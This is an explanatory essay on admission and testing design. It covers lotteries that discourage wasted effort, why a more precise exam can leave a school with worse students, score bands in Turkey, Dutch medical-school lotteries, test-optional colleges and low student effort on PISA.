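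The rule without a jump is best for the school, but the last column shows that it isn't good for applicants. Both strong types and the weak applicants with time end up with less than under the cut-off at 1, and the busy weak applicants get nothing under either rule. Average effort is lower largely because the school offers fewer places to people who would have worked for them.

The rule with a jump at zero ranks second for the school. It gives anyone who hands in a paper a 9% chance of admission, which rises to 100% at a score of 1. Weak applicants take the 9% and do no work, while strong ones work up to a score of 1. Nobody is worse off than under the cut-off, busy weak applicants are better off, and the school does only 0.007 worse than under its best rule. A school that cared at all about applicants' payoffs would probably choose it.

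The best rule for the school depends on the mix of applicants. A jump raises strong applicants' chance of admission at every score above it, but it also helps weak applicants who can score that high. If 60% of applicants were strong but busy, 10% were strong with time to study, and each weak type made up 15%, the rule with a jump at zero would give the school 0.339, compared with 0.323 for the line without a jump.

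The proof narrows down the possible rules in three steps. First, the school can ignore rules that give a lower chance of admission for a higher score, because nobody would choose the higher score. Second, a rule never needs to fall below the weak applicant's break-even line. Raising it to the line gives strong applicants a better chance without giving weak applicants a reason to start working. Third, every segment should have the same slope as that line, because this gives strong applicants the largest reward for a higher score that won't also lead weak applicants to work for one.

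The school can do at least as well with one jump as with two. A rule with two jumps has a middle segment. Weak applicants go to the start of the highest segment they can reach, and strong ones climb as far as they can. If the school slides the middle segment up or down a little, everyone still picks the same score, so the school's gain changes in proportion to the slide. The school can therefore keep sliding the segment in whichever direction does not lower its gain until it merges with the segment above or below, which removes one jump.

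### Extra study time for everyone

A menu can't do much for applicants with hardly any time. On the break-even line, a strong applicant with a time budget of 0.1 can score only 0.2, which gives them an 18% chance of admission. Beyhaghi and colleagues therefore also consider giving applicants more time. In their example, the school is a city's only selective public high school, and a separate scholarship programme pays to free up applicants' time. It might run errands for families, or give pupils enough money to cut back on paid work. Nobody can see which applicants are strong or busy, so everyone gets the same amount of extra time, which they can spend as leisure if they prefer.

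Only strong applicants use the extra time to study. On the break-even line, additional effort earns a strong applicant two points per unit and raises their chance of admission at a rate of 1.82 per unit. For a weak applicant, that rate is exactly 1, which only offsets the added effort. In the example, an extra 0.02 of time raises a busy strong applicant's chance from 91% to almost 95% and leaves them 0.016 better off after subtracting the added effort.

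With an extra 0.05 in their budget, the busy strong applicants can reach a score of 1.1. The school can then set a cut-off at 1.1 and select perfectly, without a lottery. Weak applicants with time now have a budget of 1.05, but reaching 1.1 would use 1 of it, the whole value of a place. The same reasoning applies to any pair of skill levels. Weak applicants won't put in more than a place is worth, however much time they have, so they gain nothing by scoring above the low skill. Strong applicants can reach a score equal to the low skill once their budget is at least the low skill divided by the high skill, which is 0.55 here.

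The school is never worse off with such a subsidy, even if it can't influence the amount. However, Beyhaghi and colleagues leave out the cost of the subsidy. Their theorem gives the shape of the best rule with a subsidy, but not the best size of the subsidy.

The subsidy can leave applicants worse off. In the example with equal shares nobody loses, and the payoff of busy strong applicants rises from 0.41 to 0.45. But when 60% of applicants are strong and busy, every applicant ends up with less. Before the subsidy, the school's best rule left every strong applicant with 0.50 and every weak one with 0.09. With an extra 0.05 for everyone, the school can select perfectly, but only by requiring a score of 1.1. Strong applicants then spend 0.55 and keep 0.45, and weak ones get nothing. These payoffs don't count the free time as a benefit in itself. If it is worth 0.05 to each applicant, the strong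 ones break even and the weak ones still lose about 0.04. Beyhaghi and colleagues give a similar warning, and note that Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan found in 2019 that subsidizing disadvantaged people can harm them.

### How much the school has to know

To draw the break-even line, the school has to know how skilled the weak applicants are. If it believes their skill is 1.1 when it is really 1.2, it draws the line too steep. Weak applicants with time then work enough to be sure of a place, and busy ones work enough for a 55% chance. The school's gain falls from 0.239 to 0.123, which is less than the 0.175 it would get from a plain cut-off at 1. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the school draws the line for a skill of 1.2 when the true skill is 1.1, it still gains 0.229. So a school that isn't sure should make the line flatter than its best guess suggests.

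The example also has a wide gap between weak and strong applicants. If the weak applicants' skill were 1.4, just under the required 1.5, the school would have to cut the chance of admission at a score of 1 to 71% to keep them from trying for it, and would gain only 0.18. The cut-off at 1 gives 0.225, since admitting someone with a skill of 1.4 does little harm. The best rule has a jump at zero and gives 0.236. Everyone gets a 29% chance for handing in a paper, and the chance rises to 100% at a score of 1.

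The theorem doesn't cover three or more skill levels, and real applicants differ by small degrees. A cut-off that weak applicants won't try to reach will still attract people in the middle, including some the school would rather not admit. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, allow a whole range of types, although in their model effort only inflates a score. When there are places for a large share of applicants, the best rule again involves chance. People well above the cut-off get a place, and those around it face a lottery in which a higher score helps, but not enough to make inflating it worthwhile. People slightly above this band also benefit, because they face less pressure from those below them. But Li and Qiu's planner also cares about applicants' payoffs, and the lottery makes the match between people and places slightly worse. The saved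 effort outweighs that loss, whereas in Beyhaghi and colleagues' model the lottery improves the selection itself.

Lotteries can help only so much when the private trait that distorts scores varies widely among applicants. Qian and Yu show that when applicants can inflate their scores, the benefit of using those scores shrinks towards zero as applicants with similar credentials differ more in their ability to inflate them. This holds under any rule, including one that offers a menu of lotteries.

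### A fixed number of places

Beyhaghi and colleagues consider one applicant at a time, so the number admitted can vary with the rule. Most schools have a fixed number of places. Suppose our school has places for half its applicants and admits the highest scorers. Weak applicants with time to study will score just over 1, enough to beat the busy strong applicants, and the school will gain only 0.025 per applicant.

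The school could instead hold a lottery among everyone who scores at least 1. If only strong applicants tried, all of them would get in, so some weak applicants with time would be tempted to try too. They would keep joining until the chance of admission fell to 0.91, where the effort is no longer worth it. At that point, about one in five of them takes part, and the school gains 0.209. The school doesn't have to work out the right odds, because applicants' decisions set them.

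*Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) studies competition for a fixed number of places in more detail. The score is again skill multiplied by a measure of effort, but there are many skill levels and no budgets. The paper compares rules that give everyone above some rank the same chance of admission. With places for a fifth of applicants, for example, the school could admit the top fifth outright or give each of the top two-fifths a one-half chance. The second rule halves the effort cost of the person who only just qualifies. With the paper's illustrative skill and cost curves, the average effort cost per applicant falls from 0.13 to 0.08, while the total value of the places is 0.20 per applicant.

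In the model, this kind of randomness hurts the school, because the school values the score itself, including the part that comes from effort. In the same illustration, the average score of admitted applicants falls from 1.60 to 1.01. A more elaborate rule with three levels can sometimes be better than admitting the top scorers, even for the school, because it makes the very best applicants compete harder.

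The disagreement with Beyhaghi and colleagues is about whether studying for the test teaches applicants anything useful. If it doesn't, it's an improvement when the weak applicants with time stop spending 0.91 each. If it does, the lottery has removed their reason to learn. Liu and colleagues also consider a society that values everyone's scores, including those of rejected applicants. They find that a moderate amount of randomness can be best, because applicants who are certain to be rejected have no reason to study, and a pure lottery gives nobody a reason to.

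In the model, one group of applicants has a better environment, such as a well-resourced school, which multiplies the score that any amount of effort produces. When equally skilled applicants from both groups reach the cutoff, the disadvantaged ones have to work harder for the same chance of admission. Making admission more random narrows that difference in effort, and a pure lottery removes it.

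In *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025) estimated that applicants' utility in Turkey would rise by about 32% if students with roughly the lowest 63% of scores were assigned at random to the lowest-ranked 63% of places. The gain would come from less cramming rather than better selection.

### Would people accept it?

Dutch medical schools have come close to using a menu of this kind. *How Different Medical School Selection Processes Call upon Different Personality Characteristics* describes admission at Groningen for students who started between 2009 and 2011. About 15% of applicants had a school average of at least 8 out of 10 and got in automatically. The others could take part in a selection procedure, and anyone who failed it entered a lottery in which better grades brought better odds. This shows that a country can run such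 a system, but it doesn't test the theory, because nobody set the odds to make weaker pupils indifferent to studying and the odds depended on grades earned over years.

The guaranteed place for top scorers was added later. In the 1990s, Tes' *Lottery costs top medical student university place* reported that Meike Vernooy, a 17-year-old with an average of 9.6, lost in the draw when 6,072 people applied for 1,750 places. Erasmus University in Rotterdam tried to admit her anyway, and the government reprimanded it. The public outrage led to an official review. In Beyhaghi and colleagues' model, a lottery is useful only at scores that weaker applicants would be willing to work for, so there is no reason to reject someone like her.

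The menu still rejects some applicants whom the school knows to be strong. On the break-even line, weak applicants do no work, so anyone who scores 1 must be a strong applicant with little time. The school has to turn away one in eleven of them anyway, because if it admitted them all, weak applicants with time would soon start working for a score of 1. A head teacher would have trouble explaining these rejections to parents. People may also doubt that the draw is honest, and *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) gives this as a reason for leaving lotteries out of its model.

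In *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions*, Wouters, Croiset and colleagues (2018) expect rejection by lottery to hurt self-esteem less than rejection on personal grounds, though they say that researchers have studied this very little. But applicants to a pure lottery can't do anything to improve their chances.

The Netherlands replaced its national admission lottery with selection by the medical schools, in stages that ended in 2017. According to *Investigating the support for equitable admissions policies in health professions education*, admission to health degrees became more unequal during this change. Under full selection, the odds of getting in were 27% higher for applicants who had a registered health professional as a parent, and 28% higher for those from the wealthiest tenth of households. Wouters and colleagues mention expensive training courses as one possible cause,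 although the evidence that such courses work is inconclusive.

The schools gained little in return. Wouters and colleagues cite a calculation that selection raised the share of successful students from 81.3% to 83.1%, or about six students per medical school. About four in five applicants would have succeeded without selection, so no rule could have improved much on a lottery. In the worked example, half of the applicants fall below the required level, so there is much more to gain from identifying them.

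Some Dutch medical schools have gone back to admitting students by lottery. Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* counts three of the eight, while a fourth, Utrecht, fills 80% of its places that way. Groningen was the first, in 2025, and gives every eligible applicant the same chance. The University of Groningen's *UG framework for admission to fixed quota degree programmes* (2023) lets faculties choose an unweighted lottery, selection or a combination of the two, but rules out a weighted lottery because equal opportunity and selection would conflict.

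Beyhaghi and colleagues would disagree, since they think it is unfair for a less skilled applicant to have a better chance than a more skilled one. By that standard, their menu is fairer than a cut-off that admits weak applicants with time or an equal lottery, which ignores skill. But even their best rule without a subsidy guarantees a place to a strong applicant with time and gives an equally strong but busy one a 91% chance.

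## Entrance exams and the case for a less precise test

Beyhaghi and colleagues' model leaves out the luck in a real exam mark. A school can reduce that luck by setting more questions and marking more carefully. But Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, show that once an exam is fairly accurate, making it more accurate can leave the school with worse students. Greater accuracy would always help the school if candidates prepared the same amount whatever the exam was like, but preparing is more attractive to them when it reliably raises their marks.

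### An exam with luck in it

In Si and Zhou's model, a candidate with skill θ chooses a level of preparation e, which costs e/θ. This is the same cost as the pianists' q/s, and a place is again worth 1. The school sees the score

s = e + error

where the error is random and as likely to be positive as negative. The smaller the errors tend to be, the more precise the exam. The school accepts everyone whose score is above a standard. In Si and Zhou's numerical example, skills are spread evenly from 5 to 15, and the school gains a candidate's skill minus 11. The average skill is 10, so without an exam the school would admit nobody.

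Extra preparation matters most to a candidate whose score would otherwise be close to the standard, and does little for someone far below or safely above it. Candidates with enough skill therefore prepare to a level above the standard, with a margin in case of bad luck, while the rest do nothing and hope for a lucky score.

The school decides after seeing the scores, and it then wants to admit anyone whose expected skill, given their score, is at least 11. The passing score therefore ends up where candidates who get exactly that score have an average skill of 11. Some of the people who prepare to meet this standard have a skill below 11.

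Another outcome is that the school admits nobody, so nobody prepares. If the exam is very inaccurate, this is the only possible outcome.

### What happens as the errors shrink

The table shows the results of the example for one of the error distributions Si and Zhou use, in which large errors are exponentially rarer than small ones. If the school could see skill directly, it would gain 0.80 per candidate.

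| Average size of the error | Skill above which candidates prepare | Share admitted | School's gain per candidate | Candidates' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 | 39% | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 2.5 | 9.7 | 46% | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 53% | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 8.2 | 59% | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 65% | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Almost 0 | 7.8 | 72% | 0.28 | 0.21 |

When the average error falls from 3 to 2.5, the school benefits directly. Candidates who did no work are less likely to get in by luck, a gain to the school of 0.044 per candidate, and candidates who prepared are less likely to fail through bad luck, a gain of 0.029. But preparation also becomes less risky, so people with skills between 9.7 and 10.7 start preparing, and most of them get in. They are only slightly below the required level, so the school loses 0.057 from this, less than the two gains combined.

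When the average error falls from 1.5 to 1, the same two benefits are worth only 0.021 and 0.008, because hardly anyone was still getting in or failing by luck. The people who now start preparing have skills of about 8, three below the required level, and their chance of a place rises from almost zero to nearly 90%. The school loses 0.094 as a result, more than three times what it gains.

Si and Zhou prove that the school's gain always eventually falls as the test becomes more precise, provided the school wouldn't want to admit candidates at random. Their proof assumes that each extra unit of preparation is equally burdensome, but they find the same rise and fall in simulations where each extra unit is more burdensome than the last, and in others where candidates can only prepare fully or not at all.

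The yes-or-no decision matters to the result. Si and Zhou also look at a case in which the reward rises smoothly with the candidate's estimated ability, as it might if employers set wages by exam mark. A more precise exam then makes everybody work harder, but nobody jumps from no effort to a lot, and the estimates keep improving.

### Keeping to a standard

The school could avoid the problem if it could commit to a standard. With an almost perfect exam, it could announce a standard of 11. For a candidate with a skill of 11, the effort needed to reach that standard would cancel out the whole value of a place, so nobody weaker would try, and the school would gain the full 0.80.

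If only able candidates have prepared, someone who scores just below 11 must be an able candidate who had bad luck, so once the scores arrive the school will want to admit them. Candidates who expect this prepare a little less, and slightly weaker people find it worth preparing too. The standard falls to about 7.8. By then the people who prepared have an average skill of 11.4, but those who score exactly at the standard have an average skill of only 11, because weaker candidates leave themselves a smaller margin for bad luck. The school therefore has no reason to lower the standard further.

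Si and Zhou show that a school that can commit to a standard always benefits from a more precise exam. Candidates are worse off under this commitment. Their average payoff falls from 0.21 to 0.06 in the example with an almost perfect exam.

A school that can't commit to a standard might instead choose a less precise exam. In the example, it would do best with an average error of about 2.6. But this works only if candidates can see that the exam is imprecise. If the school can privately choose how carefully to mark, it will mark as carefully as possible once the scripts are in, and candidates will prepare accordingly. Even choosing the precision publicly helps the school less than committing to a standard would.

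Competition for a fixed number of places can also act as a commitment. If two candidates compete for one place, the school takes the one with the higher score and has no reason to regret this rule later. As errors in the scores vanish, the more skilled candidate always wins. Si and Zhou's warning therefore applies mainly to schools, lenders and funding bodies that can accept more people when more of them look good.

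### Who gains from a more precise exam

Candidates on average prefer a more precise exam, as the last column of the table shows. More of them get in, and those who prepare can be more confident that their work will get them in. The ablest candidate in the example, with a skill of 15, ends up with 0.33 when the average error is 2.5 and 0.48 when the exam is almost perfect. But candidates with a skill of 6 never prepare, and a more precise exam removes their 7% chance of getting in by luck. Greater precision may therefore increase inequality between candidates.

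Exams can also be less precise for some groups than for others, for example if candidates sit them in a second language. Suppose two groups have the same range of skills, but the average error is 1 for the first group and 2.5 for the second. If the school judges each group separately, it admits 65% of the first and 46% of the second, and the second group has a lower average payoff. Judged by these rates alone, the school appears to favour the first group.

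Yet the school gains 0.46 from each candidate in the second group and only 0.30 from each in the first, because fewer weak people in the second group find it worthwhile to prepare. Given the choice, it would rather have one more application from the second group. Si and Zhou suggest that this could be a reason for institutions to recruit from groups that do worse at the admission stage. The argument works only if the exam is already more precise than the most useful level for both groups. If the second group's errors were much larger, the school would learn very little about that group's candidates from the exam.

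### Candidates who fail on purpose

In Si and Zhou's model, candidates distort the exam by working. Candidates can also distort a test without effort, by deliberately getting answers wrong. In *Optimal adaptive testing*, Deb and Stewart (2018) study tests in which each task can depend on how the candidate did on the earlier ones, as in many computerised exams and most interviews. Trying hard is no burden in their model, but a candidate may still fail a task on purpose if this leads to easier tasks or a better verdict.

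In one of their examples, the school sets a single task and has two to choose from. With 1,000 candidates, the numbers would be:

| Candidates | Number | Success rate on task A | Success rate on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, first kind | 300 | 50% | 35% |
| Good, second kind | 200 | 20% | 50% |
| Weak | 500 | 40% | 40% |

Task A is more informative than task B in a strict sense, because task B is like task A with added noise. If the school passed, at random, one in ten of the students who succeeded on task A and six in ten of those who failed it, it would get exactly the pass rates of task B.

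If everybody tried their best, the school would do best to set task A and admit those who failed it, 310 good candidates and 300 weak ones. But if failing got people in, everyone would fail on purpose. Admitting those who succeed on task A would bring in 190 good candidates and 200 weak ones. With task B, the school can admit those who succeed, 205 good candidates and 200 weak ones, and everyone has a reason to try. Task B is therefore the better choice even though it is less informative, but its advantage in this example is tiny.

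This can happen only if some weak candidates are better at a task than some good ones. Deb and Stewart prove that if good candidates are at least as likely as weak ones to succeed at every task, the school should always set the most informative task, if there is one. Candidates then have no reason to fail deliberately, and the school should pass everyone with more than a certain number of successes. If a task doesn't meet this condition, there is always some mix of candidates and some less informative task for which the school does better by not relying on the first task alone. A school that selects for general ability therefore has little reason to worry about deliberate failure, but one that wants both mathematicians and writers might have more.

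### Results in bands

In countries such as Turkey and China, the candidates with the best marks in a national exam get places at the best colleges. Able candidates still get in ahead of weaker ones, but everybody has to cram to keep up. Krishna and colleagues consider having the exam authority group results into bands and draw lots within each band for the places its students would otherwise have won by rank. They ask when this would leave every student better off.

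Suppose half the places are worth 1 and the other half are worth nothing. Without bands, the more able half of the students get the good places. The effort needed to reach the required mark would cancel out the full value of a good place for the median student, but only half of it for a student with twice that ability. If everyone is put in a single band, nobody has any reason to cram, and everyone has a one-half chance of a good place.

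The weaker half gain from the change, but whether the ablest student gains depends on how close the median student is in ability. If the median student has 60% of the ablest student's ability, the ablest was using 0.6 on effort and keeping 0.4, and so prefers a one-half chance of admission without effort. If the median student has only 30% of the ablest student's ability, the ablest was keeping 0.7 and loses from the change.

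Krishna and colleagues show that a band leaves no student worse off exactly when its ablest member is no worse off. Students above the band are then protected too, because how hard they have to work depends on the competition from below. A band tends to meet this condition when many of its members are near its upper limit in ability, since those students were competing hardest. It always does so, however much students value the different colleges, if abilities within the band are concentrated towards its upper end compared with an even spread.

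In the Turkish data, a band containing the lowest-scoring 52% of students meets this stricter condition. The 63% band described earlier depends on the estimated value of Turkish college places. Students in that band gain 83% on average, and everyone above it does as well as before.

Colleges don't gain from bands. Si and Zhou point out that without bands, the best students already go to the best colleges, so bands can only make the match worse for a college that cares about ability. The case for bands should therefore come from a ministry or an exam board, on behalf of students.

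Krishna and colleagues assume that students agree on which colleges are best, that marks contain no luck, and that cramming teaches nothing of lasting value. They acknowledge that their results apply less well when marks are noisy, but when they simulated the Turkish band with luck and resits, it still helped students at every starting level.

Krishna and colleagues also tested score bands on 602 people in a laboratory. Participants saw the mark that each college required and chose how much "virtual study material" to buy. Bands raised their total payoff by 18.9%, close to the predicted 20%. Low-ability participants gained over 70%. High-ability participants should have been unaffected but lost 1.7%, because some just above the band gave up a guaranteed place at a better college to enter the lottery. The researchers think these people may simply have liked the lottery. The required marks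 were fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't show whether students who compete with one another would cut back on cramming as predicted.

### Noisy signals in the laboratory

In *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2009), 160 people in Bonn played workers and personnel managers for 40 rounds. Each worker was either suitable for a job or not, and chose how much effort to put into a test. A suitable worker's costs were lowest at an effort of 50 and an unsuitable worker's at 40. Workers earned 100 points for being hired, and managers earned 100 points for hiring a suitable worker or rejecting an unsuitable one. Managers saw the exact effort in half the sessions, and saw it with a random error that had a standard deviation of 5 in the other half.

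These were the average gaps between the efforts of suitable and unsuitable workers in the last 20 rounds:

| Share of suitable workers | Error in the signal | Predicted gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | No | 14.1 | 7.2 |
| One third | Yes | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| Two thirds | No | 0 | 4.0 |
| Two thirds | Yes | 6.0 | 5.8 |

When two thirds of workers are suitable, the theory predicts that unsuitable workers will copy the effort of suitable ones if there are no errors, and that the two groups will choose different efforts if there are. The gap between the groups' efforts was wider with errors, but unsuitable workers never copied as fully as predicted. Workers put in more than their own cheapest level of effort in 62.8% of choices with errors and 47.8% without.

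So noise changed how hard people worked, but it didn't help the managers. Their hiring rates imply that, when the signal contained errors, they made the right decision about three percentage points less often if a third of workers were suitable, and about five points less often if two thirds were. This doesn't refute Si and Zhou, because there were only two kinds of worker, and so nobody in the middle who might have tried only because the signal was more precise. But it suggests that the advantage of a less precise test depends on having many candidates who are just short of the required level.

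In another experiment, *Noisy signaling* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) found that participants moved from separating to pooling as noise increased. With little noise, they separated even where, in theory, separation could not last. In an earlier version of the study, *Noisy signaling* (2009), high-quality participants who still tried to stand out sent costlier signals as noise increased. A school that makes its exam less precise might therefore find that some able candidates work harder, while others stop trying to distinguish themselves.

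### How much preparation distorts real scores

These models matter for real exams only if preparation moves scores a lot. In the Turkish data, about a third of the lowest scorers had taken preparatory courses, compared with nearly all of the highest. This gap doesn't measure the courses' effect, since ambitious students are more likely to take them. In 1999, Donald Powers and Donald Rock compared coached and uncoached candidates for the American SAT and estimated that coaching added about 8 points to the verbal score and 18 to the mathematics score, each on a scale from 200 to 800. These effects are small, but they leave out practice at home and years at a better school.

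If a test score is the product of skill and effort, and poorer students have less time and money for preparation, they should do better at college than richer students with the same scores. In 2024, John Friedman, Bruce Sacerdote and Michele Tine found that, at a group of highly selective American colleges, students with the same SAT or ACT score earned similar grades whatever their family background. This is evidence against the idea that poorer students have much more skill than their scores suggest, at least at these colleges. But the comparison covers only students who enrolled, and poorer students might face difficulties at college that lower their grades.

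### Why colleges make tests optional

In 2019, a third of the more than 900 American colleges that accepted the Common Application, a shared application form, did not require test scores. Many colleges say that not requiring scores helps them admit a more diverse class, because some groups score lower. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, in *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, find this argument puzzling because a college that sees the scores can still decide how much weight to give them. Dartmouth, for example, treats a score of 1400 as a greater achievement when the student attends a lower-scoring school in a poorer area.

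They argue that a college can replace any test-optional policy with one that requires scores and also asks applicants whether they would have submitted them if they had a choice. If the college ignores the scores of those who answer no, every applicant has the same chances and the same reasons to study as before, so the college does exactly as well. It can often do better by using those scores. The argument holds even if applicants prepare in secret and some find preparation much easier than others do.

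It does require a college that can commit to its policy, whereas Si and Zhou's problem arises when a school can't, so making the test optional wouldn't solve it. If a college can't commit to treating missing scores leniently, it will assume that an applicant who withholds a score has a low one. Applicants with good scores will submit them, those with middling scores will then have to do the same, and eventually almost everybody will. Yet 43% of students using the Common Application in 2022–23 did not submit scores. Dessein and colleagues suggest that this may mean students believe colleges' promises not to penalise them for withholding scores.

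They therefore look for other reasons to stop requiring scores. They say that having to take the test may put some people off applying, but they consider this burden small outside a pandemic, since the SAT takes about three hours and low-income students don't have to pay the fee. Other students refuse on principle to apply to colleges that require scores. A test-optional policy may also show applicants that a college values things tests don't measure. A less flattering explanation is that only applicants with good scores submit them, which raises the college's reported average and so its ranking.

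Social pressure is another possible explanation. Suppose a college prefers an applicant who scored 1250 to one who scored 1400, because of everything else it knows about them. Outsiders who care more about scores may object. If the college never sees the scores, outsiders have less to object to. The college makes somewhat worse decisions by its own standards, but Dessein and colleagues argue that avoiding these disputes can be worth more to it than the lost information.

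## Tests that carry no stakes for the person taking them

Candidates prepare for an entrance exam because admission depends on it. Governments also run tests that have no consequences for the students who take them, in order to compare schools or countries. Coaching is less of a worry with these tests because students have little reason to prepare, but they may not try very hard during the test either.

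### An able student who doesn't try

In Beyhaghi and colleagues' model of admission, students work only for the chance of a place, so they would not answer any questions on a test that didn't offer one. Real students do answer questions on such tests, because they enjoy the problems, feel they ought to, or dislike doing badly. These motives vary from person to person and may have little to do with skill.

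Suppose again that a score is skill times effort, and that 1 is the most effort anyone can put into the test.

| Student | Skill | Effort when nothing is at stake | Score | Score with an effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.3 |

The average student outscores the able one, although the able student would score much higher if both tried. A teacher who sees only the score of 0.8 can't tell whether it reflects low skill or low effort.

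If something made an able, an average and a weak student all try their hardest, their scores would rise by 1.2, 0.12 and 0.18 respectively. So a small gain can mean that a student was already trying, or that the student had too little skill for extra effort to help much.

Low effort doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between countries. If students everywhere made 60% of their full effort, every country's average would fall by the same proportion and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking is distorted when students in some countries try harder than students in others.

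### Paying students to try

The best-known test of this kind is PISA, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives to 15-year-olds every few years. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took it in 2025. Schleicher (2026), the OECD's education director, notes in *PISA 2025* that students do not revise for the test and that it does not affect their grades, but that ministers study the results closely.

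Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, tested whether effort explains part of the gap between the United States, which ranked 36th in mathematics in 2012, and Shanghai, which ranked first. They gave tenth-grade students 25 old PISA mathematics questions and 25 minutes to answer them. Just before starting, some of the American students received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for every wrong or blank answer. Students in Shanghai got an equivalent sum in Chinese currency, based on the price of a Big Mac. Because nobody knew about the money in advance, it could change how hard students worked during the test but not how much they had prepared.

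The detailed figures here come from the 2017 working paper, which covers 447 students at two American schools and 280 at three schools in Shanghai. The 2019 version adds a fourth Shanghai school, and its overall result is the same.

| | United States | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Extra correct answers with payment | 1.4 to 1.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| In standard deviations | 0.20 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
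| Statistically significant | Yes | No |

Without payment, many American students stopped answering in the second half of the test. With payment, the share of questions they attempted in that half rose by about 10 percentage points. The share of attempted questions they got right also rose, by about 4 points, so they weren't just guessing more.

The money helped most among students whose expected score was close to the American average of about 14 out of 25. Students with an expected score below about 11 also attempted more questions when paid, but got hardly any more right. Like the weak student in the table, they gain little from trying harder.

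Gneezy and colleagues read the Shanghai result as a sign that students there were already trying their hardest. The students might instead have been able to try harder but cared less about the money. In 2024, Danila Medvedev and three colleagues reported that money's advantage over psychological incentives is larger in Western, rich and democratic countries than elsewhere. Still, boys in Shanghai gained an estimated 1.1 questions when offered money, compared with 1.8 for American boys, while Shanghai girls hardly gained at all.

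Gneezy and colleagues estimate that the American mathematics average would rise by 22 to 24 points if the payment had the same effect on the real PISA. That would have moved the country from 36th to about 19th in 2012. They warn that the effect may not fully carry over to PISA, and that their schools were not a national sample. In 2025, Shanghai and three other Chinese jurisdictions together averaged 612 in mathematics and the United States averaged 463, so 24 more points would close about a sixth of the gap.

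A gain of this size matters more in the middle of the table, where countries' scores are close together. In the 2025 science results, only 21 points separate the United Kingdom in 8th place from Belgium in 21st.

### Finding students who don't try

Akyol, Krishna and Wang (2018), in *Taking PISA Seriously*, looked for signs of low effort in the test itself, which avoids the expense of running an experiment in every country. In 2015, 58 countries and economies gave PISA on computers, which recorded how long each student spent on each question. The researchers used the science questions and had two reasons to suspect low effort when a student left some blank. PISA doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers, so a guess at a multiple-choice question can only help. Students also had plenty of time, taking about 18 minutes on average over each 30-minute block.

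They counted a student as "non-serious" if at least one of four descriptions applied. The first three applied only if the student had more than five minutes left.

| What the student did | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Looked at one or more multiple-choice questions at the end without answering | 4.2% |
| Left two or more other multiple-choice questions blank after looking at them | 7.0% |
| Never opened three or more questions | 9.3% |
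| Answered three or more questions unusually fast, and less accurately than the rest | 8.9% |

The accuracy comparison in the last row keeps the rule from flagging very able students who are simply quick. In total, 25.7% of students fit at least one of the four descriptions. K-12 Dive reports shares of 14% in Korea, 23% in the United States and 67% in Brazil.

These percentages depend on the researchers' cut-offs, which they chose so that no single description covered more than a tenth of students. Education Week (2018) reported that both Krishna and Miyako Ikeda of the OECD called the measures judgement calls. Still, the flagged students behaved as if they weren't trying. Excluding those who never opened some questions, they spent about as long as other students on questions they got right, but less time on questions they got wrong. Other students spent about the same time on both, presumably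 because they kept working on problems they couldn't solve.

Richer students and those with lower mathematics scores were more likely to rush through PISA or leave questions blank. Students who stopped partway were more often girls, poorer, and better at mathematics. In countries where school tests have serious consequences, students who sat more standardised tests were less likely to take PISA seriously. Akyol and colleagues suggest that these students may be tired of exams. If so, high stakes on one test reduce effort on another.

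To estimate what the scores would have been, the researchers replaced each skipped or rushed answer with a prediction. They based it on the student's other answers, the student's background and school, and the answers of students who had the same questions in the same order. Then they ranked the countries again:

- A country whose students alone started trying could rise by up to 15 places.
- If students everywhere started trying, no country would move by more than 5 places.
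- A country whose students alone did not start trying could fall by up to 10 places.

New Zealand came 17th in PISA. According to Offsetting Behaviour's *Low stakes PISA* (2018), it would rise to 13th if students everywhere took the test seriously, and fall to 26th if students everywhere except New Zealand did. The American rise from 36th to 19th in Gneezy and colleagues' simulation also assumes a one-sided change, with all other countries staying as they are.

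A country can have many students who don't try without ranking lower because of it. More than half of the students in the Dominican Republic didn't take the test seriously, but the country wouldn't have moved up if they had, because the answers they were predicted to give with effort were mostly wrong too.

The predictions assume that a student who skipped a question would have done as well on it as similar students who attempted it. This is doubtful if students skip the questions they find hardest, and Akyol and colleagues found that students did skip harder questions more often. Gneezy and colleagues make the same objection to all measures of this kind, since a student may give up or guess quickly because the question is too difficult. The true effect on scores may therefore be smaller than the estimate.

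The OECD allows for some low effort by treating unanswered questions at the end of the test as if the student had never been given them. In the 2021 version of the study, Akyol and colleagues found that this corrects only about half of the bias.

### Effort in the latest PISA round

Students in the 2025 PISA round rated how hard they had tried. *A PISA puzzle I cannot quite let go of* (Pedro, 2026), a post by a Flemish education blogger, reports an average rating of 7.16 out of 10 in OECD countries. Almost three-quarters of students said they would have tried harder if the test had counted towards their grades. Schleicher confirms that students reported less effort than in 2022 and 2018.

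The answers also differ between countries. In 2022, according to the Western Australian teachers' union SSTUWA, 47% of students in Türkiye and 81% in Denmark said they did not fully try. Three years later, Türkiye was 16 points ahead of Denmark in science. Some of that lead could come from effort, but Turkish and Danish students may also mean different things when they say they tried.

Reading scores in OECD countries fell by 25 points between 2018 and 2025, which Schleicher equates to more than a year of learning. Over the same period, the frequency of quick but wrong answers in reading nearly doubled, to 9%. The fall was largest among the most advantaged quarter of students. Akyol and colleagues found that richer students were more likely to rush or leave questions blank, so this pattern would fit a decline in effort, but also other explanations.

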